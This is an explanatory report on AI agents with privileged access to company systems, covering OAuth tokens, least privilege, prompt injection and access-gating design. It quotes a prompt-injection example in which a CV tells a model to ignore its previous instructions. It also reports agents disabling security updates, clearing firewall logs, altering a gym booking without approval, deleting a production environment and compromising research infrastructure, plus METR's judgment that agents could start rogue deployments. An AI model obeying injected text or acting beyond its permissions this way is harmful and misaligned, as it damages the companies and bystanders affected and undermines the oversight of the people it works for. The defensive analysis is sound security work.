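# AI agents with privileged access to company systems and data: control and accountability

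## What a company hands over and what it keeps

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, using ordinary software tools such as a mailbox search, a database query or a command line on a server. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to find and summarise every recent email about an event and save the summary to a text file. The agent searches the mail, opens the messages it finds and writes the file, though nobody has told it to take those steps in that order.

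A company that connects an agent to its own systems and data (the deploying company) usually gets the model, or the whole agent, from an outside firm (the vendor). The agent can do little without permissions, and many of the jobs that companies most want done need privileged access. This is permission to do what ordinary users cannot, such as delete a database or read everyone's mail. Many of these jobs also involve production systems, the live systems that customers or staff depend on, rather than the test copies, called staging.

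Such access is already common. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey in which 56% of organisations had agents working with internal applications, 49% with software rented over the internet and 44% with cloud infrastructure. Only 15% kept agents out of production. The survey's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), gives the sample as 228 IT and security professionals and discloses that Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the work and helped write the questions. The percentages probably describe companies that already worry about the subject better than they describe companies in general.

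How much control a company keeps depends on what access it gives the agent. This is easiest to see by following one request from start to finish.

### From a request to an action

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) follows a deliberately routine request. An employee asks a desktop assistant to fetch the third-quarter board deck from the company's file store, which the assistant has never used.

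The request goes to the model with a list of the available tools and the format each tool's inputs must take. The model replies with a structured request that gives a tool's name and arguments, such as "fetch file" and which file to fetch. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. Either the customer's own code or Anthropic's servers carry out the operation.

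The software around the model now contacts the file store, which refuses the request because it came without a credential, meaning a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission. The refusal points to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens for this file store. The employee logs in there and agrees to let the assistant read files. The authorization server issues a token, and the assistant repeats its request with the token attached. This arrangement is called an OAuth grant, after the standard that defines it. The user consents to an outside application acting on their account, and the application uses a token instead of the user's password. Letting a scheduling app see a work calendar usually involves the same kind of grant.

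The file store then checks that the token comes from an authorization server it trusts, names this file store rather than another service, and has not expired. It also checks that the token's scope, the set of operations it covers, includes reading this collection. If the token passes, the file store returns the deck and the contents go back to the model, which either picks another tool or finishes.

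None of these checks covers the reason for the request. The token in the example is a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define as one that any party in possession of it can use to get access. A scope limits the operations a token allows, but not the purpose they are used for. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an ordinary scope for sending email does not specify the task, the recipient or any limit on the content. So a token that an employee granted for emailing a report to the board can also be used to email it to a competitor.

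The gap widens over time because the employee consents only once. As Dissanayaka notes, the agent may draw on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the employee never imagined. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US standards agency NIST, includes among its open questions how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

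File stores never checked employees' reasons either, but companies could rely on employees' judgement and the prospect of losing their jobs. With conventional software, companies relied on the code. A service account, as Surapani and colleagues put it, runs a stable program against predefined resources, and an engineer could read that program to find out what it would do with its credential. An agent decides what to do as it runs, partly on the basis of text that nobody at the company has read. When an agent passes the same file store check, the company can therefore infer less about how it will use its access.

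*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses *authority* for all the resources an agent may reach and effects it may produce, and *permission* for one allowed operation. A *grant* passes part of a user's authority to the agent for a task, under stated conditions. An *approval* is a person's explicit agreement to a sensitive step. Having a tool available is none of these, because it only means the agent can call the tool.

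These distinctions matter most when an agent combines steps. A company can permit an agent to read a document without permitting it to send the document elsewhere. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that could process some records either locally or through a hosted service. Both routes produce the same report, but the second discloses the records to another company. In a simple set-up, the file store checks whether the agent may read the records, and the outside service checks whether it may upload them. If the agent holds valid credentials for both, neither check stops the disclosure. Surapani and colleagues count this combination of permitted reading and a tool that transmits data among the main threats.

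### Three kinds of access

An agent that operates production systems can restart servers, install updates, change settings and delete records. It can do harm by deleting data or causing an outage, even if no one intends it to. Six national cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe such cases in joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In one, an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime disables security updates because they force reboots.

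In another of the agencies' cases, a company gives an agent write access to the file systems of its devices so that it can install patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch to every device and to clean up the firewall logs. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The company loses logs that an investigator would have wanted.

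Permission to read internal messages creates a risk of disclosure, even though reading changes nothing in the mailbox. The agencies' example of an overly broad permission is a calendar bot that can see every meeting in the company when it needs only those of the person asking. Such a bot can reveal a planned merger or a dismissal to anyone who asks the right question. Once an outsider has read a message, the company cannot undo the disclosure, whereas it can restore a deleted table from a backup.

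Mail poses a further problem because an agent that can read an inbox also takes in text from strangers. This allows prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may comply.

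A database can keep a command separate from the data it acts on, but the weakness arises because a language model receives its instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between them. David C therefore doubts that developers will ever fully remove the weakness, and passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. By this rule, an agent that reads outside mail should not have administrator's tools, since nobody would give those to a random correspondent. It is therefore risky to give one agent access to both the shared inbox and the servers.

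Reading source code and writing it carry separate risks. An agent that can read a repository can copy the code somewhere it should not be, and may also find credentials in the files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists long-lived credentials that developers embed in configuration among the worst habits surrounding service accounts. Where developers do this, an agent with permission to read the files can also get into any system those credentials unlock. Christodorescu and colleagues include a leak of secrets from Devin, a coding agent, among their eleven case studies of attacks.

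An agent that can write code can introduce a fault, either by mistake or because an attacker prompted it to. The fault has no effect until the company releases the code to production, so write access to code is in effect slower access to production, and reviewers have a chance to catch the fault first. Half of the organisations in Baron's survey used coding agents, and 35% had agents working in their development pipelines.

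### Whose identity the agent uses

Every credential belongs to an identity, so the deploying company has to choose which identity the agent will use. The agent can act as the employee who assigned the task, use a shared service account (one that belongs to no person and is used by several programs), or have an identity of its own. Microsoft supports the first and third options in Entra, its identity service. An assistant can hold delegated permissions and act for a signed-in user, while an agent that monitors network logs in the background uses its own identity. For its Agent 365 product, Microsoft says a separate identity suits scheduled work that doesn't need a user's context.

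Practice is a good deal messier. When Baron asked how an agent's identity is typically represented, many organisations gave more than one answer:

| Identity the agent acts under | Share of organisations |
| --- | --- |
| An application or workload identity (one that belongs to the running software) | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
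| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The choice of identity determines what the agent can access and whose name appears in the log. An agent using an employee's identity can inherit all of the employee's permissions, including those unrelated to its task, and its actions look like the employee's own. An agent using a shared account inherits every permission ever added to that account for any program. Only 32% of the organisations surveyed could very clearly tell agents' actions from people's. The Cloud Security Alliance's headline that 68% cannot clearly tell them apart slightly overstates this result, because the 68% includes every organisation that did not answer "very clearly".

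Shared credentials are also easier to steal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that an organisation never changes or that several agents share. The attacker then acts under the agent's identity, and software that monitors for unusual behaviour may not flag the activity.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rejects the service account as a model for agents, because an agent chooses its actions from inputs the developer never saw and can pass work on to other agents. It proposes giving the agent an identity that lasts minutes, and a delegation instead of a general entitlement. The delegation is a token that specifies the person the agent acts for, the task, the permitted tools and types of action, where the agent may send data, a budget and an expiry. By contrast, the token for the board deck covered reading from one file store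 and did not specify the task.

### Least privilege, standing access and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the rule that anyone or anything should hold only the permissions its job needs. Christodorescu and colleagues apply this rule to an agent told to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but it may not access anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the correct permissions change, and nobody could have written them down before the user typed the request.

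A company can give an agent a permission its task does not need (an over-grant) or withhold one it does need (an under-grant). People tend to notice an under-grant quickly because the work stops. An over-grant can go unnoticed for years, especially under standing access, which is permission that stays in force between tasks until somebody removes it. Standing access saves people from approving the same permission repeatedly, but it also leaves permissions granted for one task in place for the next.

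The six agencies combine these elements in a hypothetical scenario in which each step is ordinary. An organisation deploys an agent to handle procurement approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and the contract repository, and it reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that everybody had rated low-risk, and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs show a trusted agent doing procurement work.

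Security engineers call the agent here a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. The attacker didn't need a login to the payment system because the agent had one. Every check worked as intended, since each system received a valid credential and acted on it. The over-grant determined how much the attacker could do, and standing access kept those permissions in place until the attacker arrived.

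This attacker had to break into a tool first, but prompt injection can produce the same result without a break-in if the agent reads a supplier email containing the right sentence. David C argues that the confused deputy is the best way to think about prompt injection in general, except that engineers could repair a conventional program to prevent this misuse, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". On that view, a company should estimate the possible damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

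### What the company still holds

A company that gives an AI agent access to its systems still keeps several controls. A number of them depend on choices the company made when it granted access, especially which identity the agent would use.

- It sets the agent's permissions and can change them later. Controlling an agent by deciding which systems, data and actions it can reach, and on what conditions, is access gating. It depends on somebody knowing what the job requires, and Booth and colleagues leave open how to establish that for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.
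- It can require a person's approval before particular actions. This depends on the action waiting for the answer, and on the person being able to see what the action would do. Where the company's own code runs the tool, that code can hold the request back. For the handful of tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, the operation has normally finished by the time the customer sees the request.
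- It can read the logs. Their value depends on whether they separate the agent's actions from everyone else's, and on whether the agent can alter them. The agencies recommend keeping agents in environments from which they cannot write to logs.
- It can revoke credentials. This depends on knowing every credential the agent holds, and on being willing to stop whatever else uses them, which on a shared account may be a lot. In Baron's survey 49% of organisations named disabling identities or revoking tokens as a way to contain an agent, and 42% named shutting down the computing environment it runs in.
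- It can restore data. This depends on a recent copy that the agent's own credentials could not reach.
- It has rights under contract and law, chiefly against the vendor. These depend on what the contract provides, including any liability cap (a term that limits how much one party can recover from the other), and on evidence of who or what caused the damage. The evidence will come largely from the logs.

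## How much access to give an agent

A company that gives an agent very little access will need those controls less often, but it will also get less work out of the agent. Organisations disagree about how much access to grant. The companies that build the most capable agents often give their own agents much the same permissions as their staff, while government security agencies advise keeping agents away from anything sensitive or critical.

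### The case for broad access

The argument for broad access is easiest to follow through a single job. In August 2026 Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, released Slack Code, which puts coding agents from several vendors into team channels. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) describes a demonstration by Jeff Wang of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Somebody reports a broken feature in an engineering channel. Devin replies in the thread, investigates and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the main version. Devin also tags the person responsible for that part of the code and tests the feature in a browser on its own computer.

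To do all this, Devin had to read the channel and the code, find out who owned the code, write to the repository and run the software. It would not have received the report without access to the channel. It could still have written a fix without the browser, but a person would have had to check whether the fix worked. Wang says that many of Cognition's bug reports come from its sales team, in Slack, so an agent confined to the repository would miss those too.

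The right permissions are also hard to list beforehand. An engineer or agent starting to investigate a fault doesn't know which log or old discussion will explain it. A company that grants permissions one at a time will therefore withhold some that the agent needs. Each time, somebody has to notice that the work has stopped, decide what to do and restart it. Wang describes engineers who start one Devin task, then move on and launch another, until each is working with dozens of agents. If two dozen agents each stopped once an hour to ask for a permission, their engineer would get a request every two and a half minutes on average.

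Cognition cites its own output as evidence that this way of working is productive. Wang says the company's merged pull requests rose tenfold in a few months while headcount grew by about 40%, or roughly seven times as many per employee. The figure comes from a vendor's product launch, counts accepted changes regardless of their size or value, and doesn't separate the effect of access from the effect of better models.

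METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides better evidence that informed companies favour broad access. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how it used AI. Secure AI Now's newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* summarises the findings. According to the article, the agents often have "permissions comparable to human employees", and Google reported using AI assistance in almost all work that involves writing code.

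These four companies know their own agents' faults better than any customer could, and they still gave the agents this access, which is some evidence in favor of granting it. But they also sell agents, so they have a reason to be seen relying on them. And when something goes wrong, they can call in the people who trained the model, which a hospital or a retailer can't do.

METR judged that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they lacked the means to make one highly robust, but expected that to change substantially within months. The participating companies could withdraw silently before approving any disclosures and could redact unpublished information about themselves. METR says it stands by its conclusions. If these terms biased the public account,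 they probably made it milder.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives some idea of how much work agents do inside one of these companies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates of how many research tasks its agents completed without human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
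| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

People who favour broad access can also point to how quickly agents improve. A company that set its permissions in March, based on what agents could do then, would by October have been refusing access for many tasks that agents had since become able to finish. Access reviews at most companies are too slow to keep up. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's top researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents.

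By the same estimates, the agents finished fewer than half of the shorter tasks without a person stepping in. Their success also varied greatly by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and at 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring presumably consists mostly of reading logs and measurements, whereas serving code ends up in a production system. So of these two kinds of task, the agents did better at the one where they probably had less need to change anything. Two kinds of task are too few to establish a pattern, but if it held elsewhere, a company could get a good part of the benefit of agents by giving them read-only access.

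Slack responds to worries about broad access by making the agent's work visible. A code channel shows its members the agent's plan and changes, and Slack archives the channel afterwards as a searchable record. A tab lists each agent session with its status and a stop button. This is an improvement on a developer working alone with an agent that no colleague can see.

It also lets more people direct the agent. Designers and product managers can join the channel and give instructions, which Slack's interim chief executive, Rob Seaman, presents as a main attraction. If the agent writes to the repository under its own identity, a colleague who has no permission to change the code can change it by asking the agent. The company may want this, but it has the same structure as the confused deputy problem.

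For now, a person at Cognition still approves every merge. Wang suspects that within about a year changes will "go through automatically". An agent allowed to write code could then change whatever that code runs, with little or no delay. Slack has also made it quicker to connect agents, letting teams add them from several other platforms in a few clicks and automating the OAuth set-up. Doing that set-up by hand was tedious, but it was one of the few times someone had to look at what access an agent was requesting.

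### The case for restriction

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, in their May 2026 guidance, advise organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The agencies say that complex models are unpredictable, which makes it hard to assess the risks fully before deployment. They add that an agent may chain tools together in ways nobody expected, so that a small error becomes a major operational problem. A company can't predict how the agent will behave, but it can find out what the agent is able to reach and limit the damage by restricting that access. This argument applies even to a very good agent with no malicious intent, if nobody can foresee its rare failures.

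The agencies also doubt that a company always loses much by refusing access. For repetitive tasks, they suggest considering all the options, including cutting back or eliminating low-value processes, which may carry less risk than an agent. If nobody reads a weekly report, for example, cancelling it would save the company more than having an agent compile it. This is a fair challenge to figures like Cognition's, which cover the work done but not how much of it was needed. The challenge is weaker when the agent's task is clearly needed, such as fixing a fault that customers have complained about.

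Few organisations seem to follow the advice strictly, as Baron's survey showed for production systems. The agencies evidently expect many readers to go further than they recommend. They begin by noting that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence, and much of their guidance covers how to design, deploy and run agents more safely.

It is also harder than it sounds to judge whether a task is low-risk. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and had also removed another customer from a waiting list. In a notice the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not reverse it. The agency repeated its advice that individuals should keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive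 tasks, avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority, and have a person review and approve the agents' actions, particularly where other people or outside services are involved.

Booking a gym class is about as harmless as any task given to an agent, and a rule that sorted tasks by risk would probably have allowed it. The harm came from what the agent was able to change in the booking system. It was small, but it fell on a stranger who had no say in whether anyone used an agent. For a deploying company, this suggests looking at the worst thing the agent could do with its permissions, and to whom, as well as its task.

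On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase told analysts that it would not let outside agents into customers' accounts to act on the customers' behalf. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called such access "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". *The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026) cites a CNBC report that an outside agent can still see some data, such as a balance, through a connector like Plaid, which links bank accounts to other software. The agent can't send money or pay a bill, and the bank gave no date for allowing more.

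The bank's most specific objection is to agents that log in with a customer's own credentials. Brown describes such an agent as an insider that the bank "didn't hire and can't scope". An OAuth grant can be limited to reading a balance, but an agent with the customer's password can try anything the customer could do online, and it looks like the customer to the bank.

The bank also can't assume that an unknown agent is benign. *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance note about a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them.

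How well a ban like this works depends on how well the bank can detect agents. JPMorgan's spokesperson told Hong that the bank blocks an agent when it detects one trying to use a customer's credentials. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that banks have already found personal agents active inside customers' accounts, and the number they missed is unknown. Meta, whose personal agent Muse connects to financial accounts through Plaid, is working with the customer-service company Sierra on a standard for such agents to identify themselves and get the customer's permission. The standard would help a bank tell agents from customers, but it wouldn't help recover a payment that an agent had sent to the wrong person.

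JPMorgan is piloting its own agent, Smart Cash, which Banking Dive describes as an AI-powered tool that automatically moves a customer's money between a current account and higher-earning brokerage products. The bank also plans to use agents in its own operations. Its chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, said that in 2026 it would have agents able to run for an hour or two at a time (Quartz, 2026). JPMorgan therefore accepts agents moving customers' money, provided the bank controls them. Its refusal also protects Smart Cash from competitors, though outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

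The JPMorgan case is less relevant to a company's own agents than it might seem. A bank gains little when a customer's agent pays a bill correctly, but it shares the consequences when the agent pays the wrong one. A company that deploys its own agent gets the benefit as well as the risk, and it can set the agent's permissions itself.

Other financial firms have set different limits on agents' access. Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* contrasts JPMorgan and other large US banks with smaller ones that are letting agents in. Hong reports that in Germany, Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. Customers can have these assistants analyse a portfolio, set up a savings plan or place a trade, but must approve each trade themselves. A bad trade may lose money, but the proceeds stay in the customer's account because the assistants can't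 make payments or withdrawals.

### Work lost against harm risked

The two positions differ over how to weigh the work a company loses by refusing access against the harm it risks by granting it. Let V be the value of the extra work a permission makes possible in a day, including the waiting it saves. Let p be the chance that the agent misuses the permission on a given day, either through its own error or because somebody has manipulated it. Let H be the loss that remains after the company has repaired what it can. On average, the permission is worth granting if V is greater than p × H.

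Some invented numbers show how much depends on reversibility. Suppose that permission to delete records saves a company $200 a day, and that one bad deletion would cost it $1 million. The permission pays only if the agent goes wrong on fewer than one day in 5,000, or about once in fourteen years. Now suppose the company keeps a backup that the agent can't reach, which cuts the lasting loss to $20,000. The permission then pays as long as the agent goes wrong on fewer than one day in 100. The agent is no more reliable than before, but the company can tolerate fifty times as many failures. (An average is a poor guide where a single loss would ruin the company, or where the loss falls on someone else, as it did at the gym.)

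Businesses differ in which actions they can reverse. JPMorgan lets outside agents read but stops them from moving money, which makes sense for a bank because a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. The same rule could seriously harm a company whose internal discussions are its most sensitive asset, because it can't undo a disclosure.

Supporters of broad access haven't measured V for any particular permission. OpenAI's estimates describe agents with whatever access the company gave them, and its published figures don't compare them with agents that had less. Finishing more tasks also doesn't necessarily produce more useful results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers the company's September figures, reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August as researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, more heavily. Available computing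 power had also grown substantially, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

Completion rates also leave out the losses that failures cause. This summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A full estimate of the value of broad access would have to subtract those two weeks.

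The advocates of restriction have measured even less. The agencies' guidance includes scenarios in which an agent does harm, but no estimate of how often such harm occurs or how much useful work an organisation gives up by following the advice. The gym booking is a real case, but only one, and the loss was minor. In the accounts by Hong and Brown, JPMorgan gives reasons for its refusal but no figures for losses caused by outside agents or for the inconvenience to customers who wanted to use one.

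A company could estimate V fairly easily by giving the same tasks to agents with and without a certain permission, then comparing how many they finish and how long they take. Estimating p is much harder because the most important failures are rare. By a standard rule of thumb, after a run of days without an incident, the company can rule out, with 95% confidence, only daily failure rates higher than three divided by the number of days. If one agent runs for 90 days without an incident, the company can rule out rates above about one failure in 30 days. If fifty agents do the same, they provide 4,500 agent-days, and the company can rule out rates above one failure in 1,500 days for each agent. That is still not enough to show that the rate is as low as the one in 5,000 that the deletion example required. These estimates also assume that the failure rate stays the same, but an attacker who finds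 a new way to manipulate the agents can raise it suddenly.

The company has far more say over H, because it chooses the permissions and keeps the backups. As Brown advises, before an agent goes into wide use, someone at the company should decide how much harm the company would accept if the agent made a mistake or an attacker manipulated it.

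## The case that access control is enough

A third position is that companies can safely give agents useful work by controlling what each agent can access, with the methods they already use for people. On this view, an agent is another privileged user, like a database administrator or an outside contractor. If it deletes the wrong table, someone gave it a permission it should not have had, and the company should correct that permission. Amazon argued this way in February 2026, when it blamed a service interruption on "misconfigured access controls" rather than on AI.

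The best argument for this position is that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, whereas training and instructions only make misuse less likely. If an agent has no permission to delete the payroll table, the database will refuse the command whether the agent has misread its task, followed an attacker's hidden instruction or pursued some aim of its own. The company doesn't have to estimate how often the agent goes wrong, which is the hardest number to find when weighing lost work against the risk of harm. The refusal also doesn't depend on how capable the model is, so it still holds after the vendor replaces the model.

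The argument holds only for credentials that the agent cannot get some other way. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit vulnerabilities or find orphaned credentials, which still work but which nobody manages. They conclude that a company must manage credentials properly everywhere, as well as limit what it gives the agent. This is consistent with the view that access control is enough, since finding and revoking old credentials is also access control, but it is a much larger job than setting up one agent correctly.

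### Fifty years of least privilege

The rule of least privilege came out of work on Multics, an early computer system shared by many users. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer listed five design principles from that work in 1974 and expanded the article with Michael Schroeder a year later. Their paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) applied least privilege to "every program and every user", which put software and people under one rule, as the privileged-user view of agents requires. They also said that the rule mainly limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it does not depend on anyone having bad intentions.

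Several of their other principles reappear in current designs for agents. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses any action that isn't on a list of allowed ones. A mistake in this list usually blocks legitimate work, so people notice it, but they may not notice when a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check to save effort, which is roughly what happens when an employee consents once and an agent relies on that consent for months. Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different people, so that no single accident or deception can open the lock.

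Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that these principles carry over to agents unchanged, but that access-control software doesn't yet apply them well. The 1975 paper dealt with users and processes opening files, whereas an agent may act for a person through a chain of other agents, and the harm may come from a series of actions that are each permitted.

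Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, a more modest claim than some of their successors make. They also thought that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms could create false confidence in the system as a whole.

### How a company builds access gating

Suppose an online shop's customer database has become slow. An engineer asks an agent to delete login records more than 90 days old from the "sessions" table, then rebuild the table's index, the structure that speeds up searches. The database also holds addresses and payments, and the engineer, as an administrator, could delete all of it.

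The company starts by giving the agent its own identity, with separate credentials and a recorded link to the engineer. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running software, as one way to do this. Without a separate identity, the agent would act as the engineer and could delete the whole database. The NIST post warns that agents often act as the employee when employees install them on their own machines under their own accounts. A separate identity also lets the company shut the agent out without locking out the engineer. But it only establishes who is asking, and Surapani and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle whether the agent may do what it asks.

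Next, the company gives the agent a "database maintenance" role, which can delete rows and rebuild indexes in operational tables. The role has no access to the address and payment tables, and it can't remove a whole table or create new accounts. The company then limits the role for this task to records more than 90 days old in the sessions table, and only for this afternoon. If the agent decides that the audit table is slow too and tries to trim it, the database rejects the command.

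A fixed role can't express conditions like these, but attribute-based control can, because it bases each decision on the properties of the requester, the object, the action and the circumstances. Someone still has to write the conditions, and few engineers will want to do that for every small job. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that do it automatically. One of them, MiniScope, selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. Others match permissions to the wording of the task, sometimes using a model, and researchers have begun to test how accurate the choices are.

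The company also has to decide what happens when one party hands work to another. In Tallam's design, an agent's effective authority is the intersection of the permissions held by everyone in the chain:

A = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Here C₁ is the set of unexpired permissions held by the person who made the request, C₂ is the same set for the first agent, and so on. The engineer can delete from every table and the agent only from the sessions table, so the intersection allows deletion only from the sessions table. If a junior analyst who can't delete anything makes the same request, the intersection contains no delete permissions, and the agent can't carry it out. This would have stopped the insider in the Australian Signals Directorate's example, who got an agent to clear firewall logs. It would not stop the agent from following an instruction hidden in a file it reads while working for the engineer,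 if the instruction required only permissions that both of them held.

When the work starts, a separate service issues the agent a token that is valid for an hour and only for this database. If an attacker found the token in a log the next morning, it would already have expired. According to the NIST post, some systems also tie a token to a secret key that stays with the program it was meant for, so a copy of the token is useless without the key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

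A stricter design never gives the agent the credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP in which a separate program, the custodian, holds it. The user approves a standardised description of an operation, and the custodian checks the approval and runs the matching operation itself. The agent therefore can't leak the credential, but it could still misuse the permission behind it by requesting a harmful operation. Only the custodian's rules or the person approving the request can prevent that.

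For this reason the company also checks each tool call and its arguments. If the agent wrote an otherwise correct deletion command but left out the date, the command would empty the sessions table. Many databases can limit an account to one table more easily than to rows of a certain age, so the database might well accept the command. Software between the agent and the database can refuse any deletion that lacks the date condition or would remove more rows than expected. ToolFence, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, also checks where sensitive values came from. With such a check, the company could accept a table name the engineer typed and reject one the agent picked up from a customer's support ticket.

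Such a check has to track what has already happened in order to stop an agent from reading confidential material and then sending it outside the company. Tallam points out that current policy engines usually evaluate each request alone and can only allow or deny it. Tallam's proposed design keeps a record of the session and can also narrow a request or pass it to a person. A working version of its core reaches a decision in a few millionths of a second, so speed should not be an obstacle. Tallam has not yet tested the full design against live agents.

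All of this fails if the agent has a route around the check. An agent that can open a command line and connect to the database directly can bypass the software in between. Complete mediation, the principle at issue here, is probably the easiest part to get wrong, because an engineer can add a new route in minutes without thinking of it as a security change.

The agent first does the job in staging, on a copy of the data, with a credential that the production database rejects. If it empties a table there, the company loses only a copy. Once an engineer has checked the result, the company runs the same script in production under a new token. Labels aren't enough to keep staging and production apart, since a setting named "test" may point to the live database. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that determines which object a request will reach before allowing it, and confirms at the moment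 of use that the object hasn't changed.

In the last step, the company blocks destructive actions that no maintenance task needs, such as deleting the database, and holds large deletions until a second person approves them. That person can catch a mistake in the request itself. If the engineer had typed 9 days instead of 90, the company would have narrowed the permissions to fit the wrong number, and the agent would have passed every earlier check. It makes sense to hold only a few actions this way, because people who see too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex, as the NIST post warns.

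### What NIST has done so far

A company can already build much of this from existing standards. Giving an agent a separate identity and an expiring token is fairly routine engineering, and the NIST post says that short-lived, tightly scoped tokens restricted to one system are available today. The post is more tentative about carrying a task's limits through a chain of people and agents. Several relevant specifications are still being developed, so narrowing permissions as agents pass work along is less settled.

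NIST has not yet produced a worked example. Its February concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, proposed a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents, and invited comments until 2 April. NIST later followed its August post with a second one, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November, reported more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper and still described the project as planned.

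The project would cover agents that a company runs internally for office work, security or software development. At first it would leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, the ones that worry JPMorgan. NIST intends to build an example in its laboratories from commercial products and publish a guide to it.

NIST wants companies to start with identity and permissions, but evidently expects them to need more. In its August post, it calls established identity practice the foundation for future agent systems, and most of the faults it lists are old ones, such as shared passwords and permissions that nobody removes. But in the concept paper it also asks how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage afterward, and another part of NIST has run a separate inquiry into securing agents.

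### The interruption of AWS Cost Explorer

AWS Cost Explorer shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, what they are spending. In December 2025 it stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The following February the *Financial Times* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarise the report and Amazon's answers to it. Amazon also published its own reply.

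| Point | *Financial Times* report | Amazon | Agreed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of an AI tool | Engineers were using Kiro | A "coincidence that AI tools were involved" | Yes on the fact, no on its importance |
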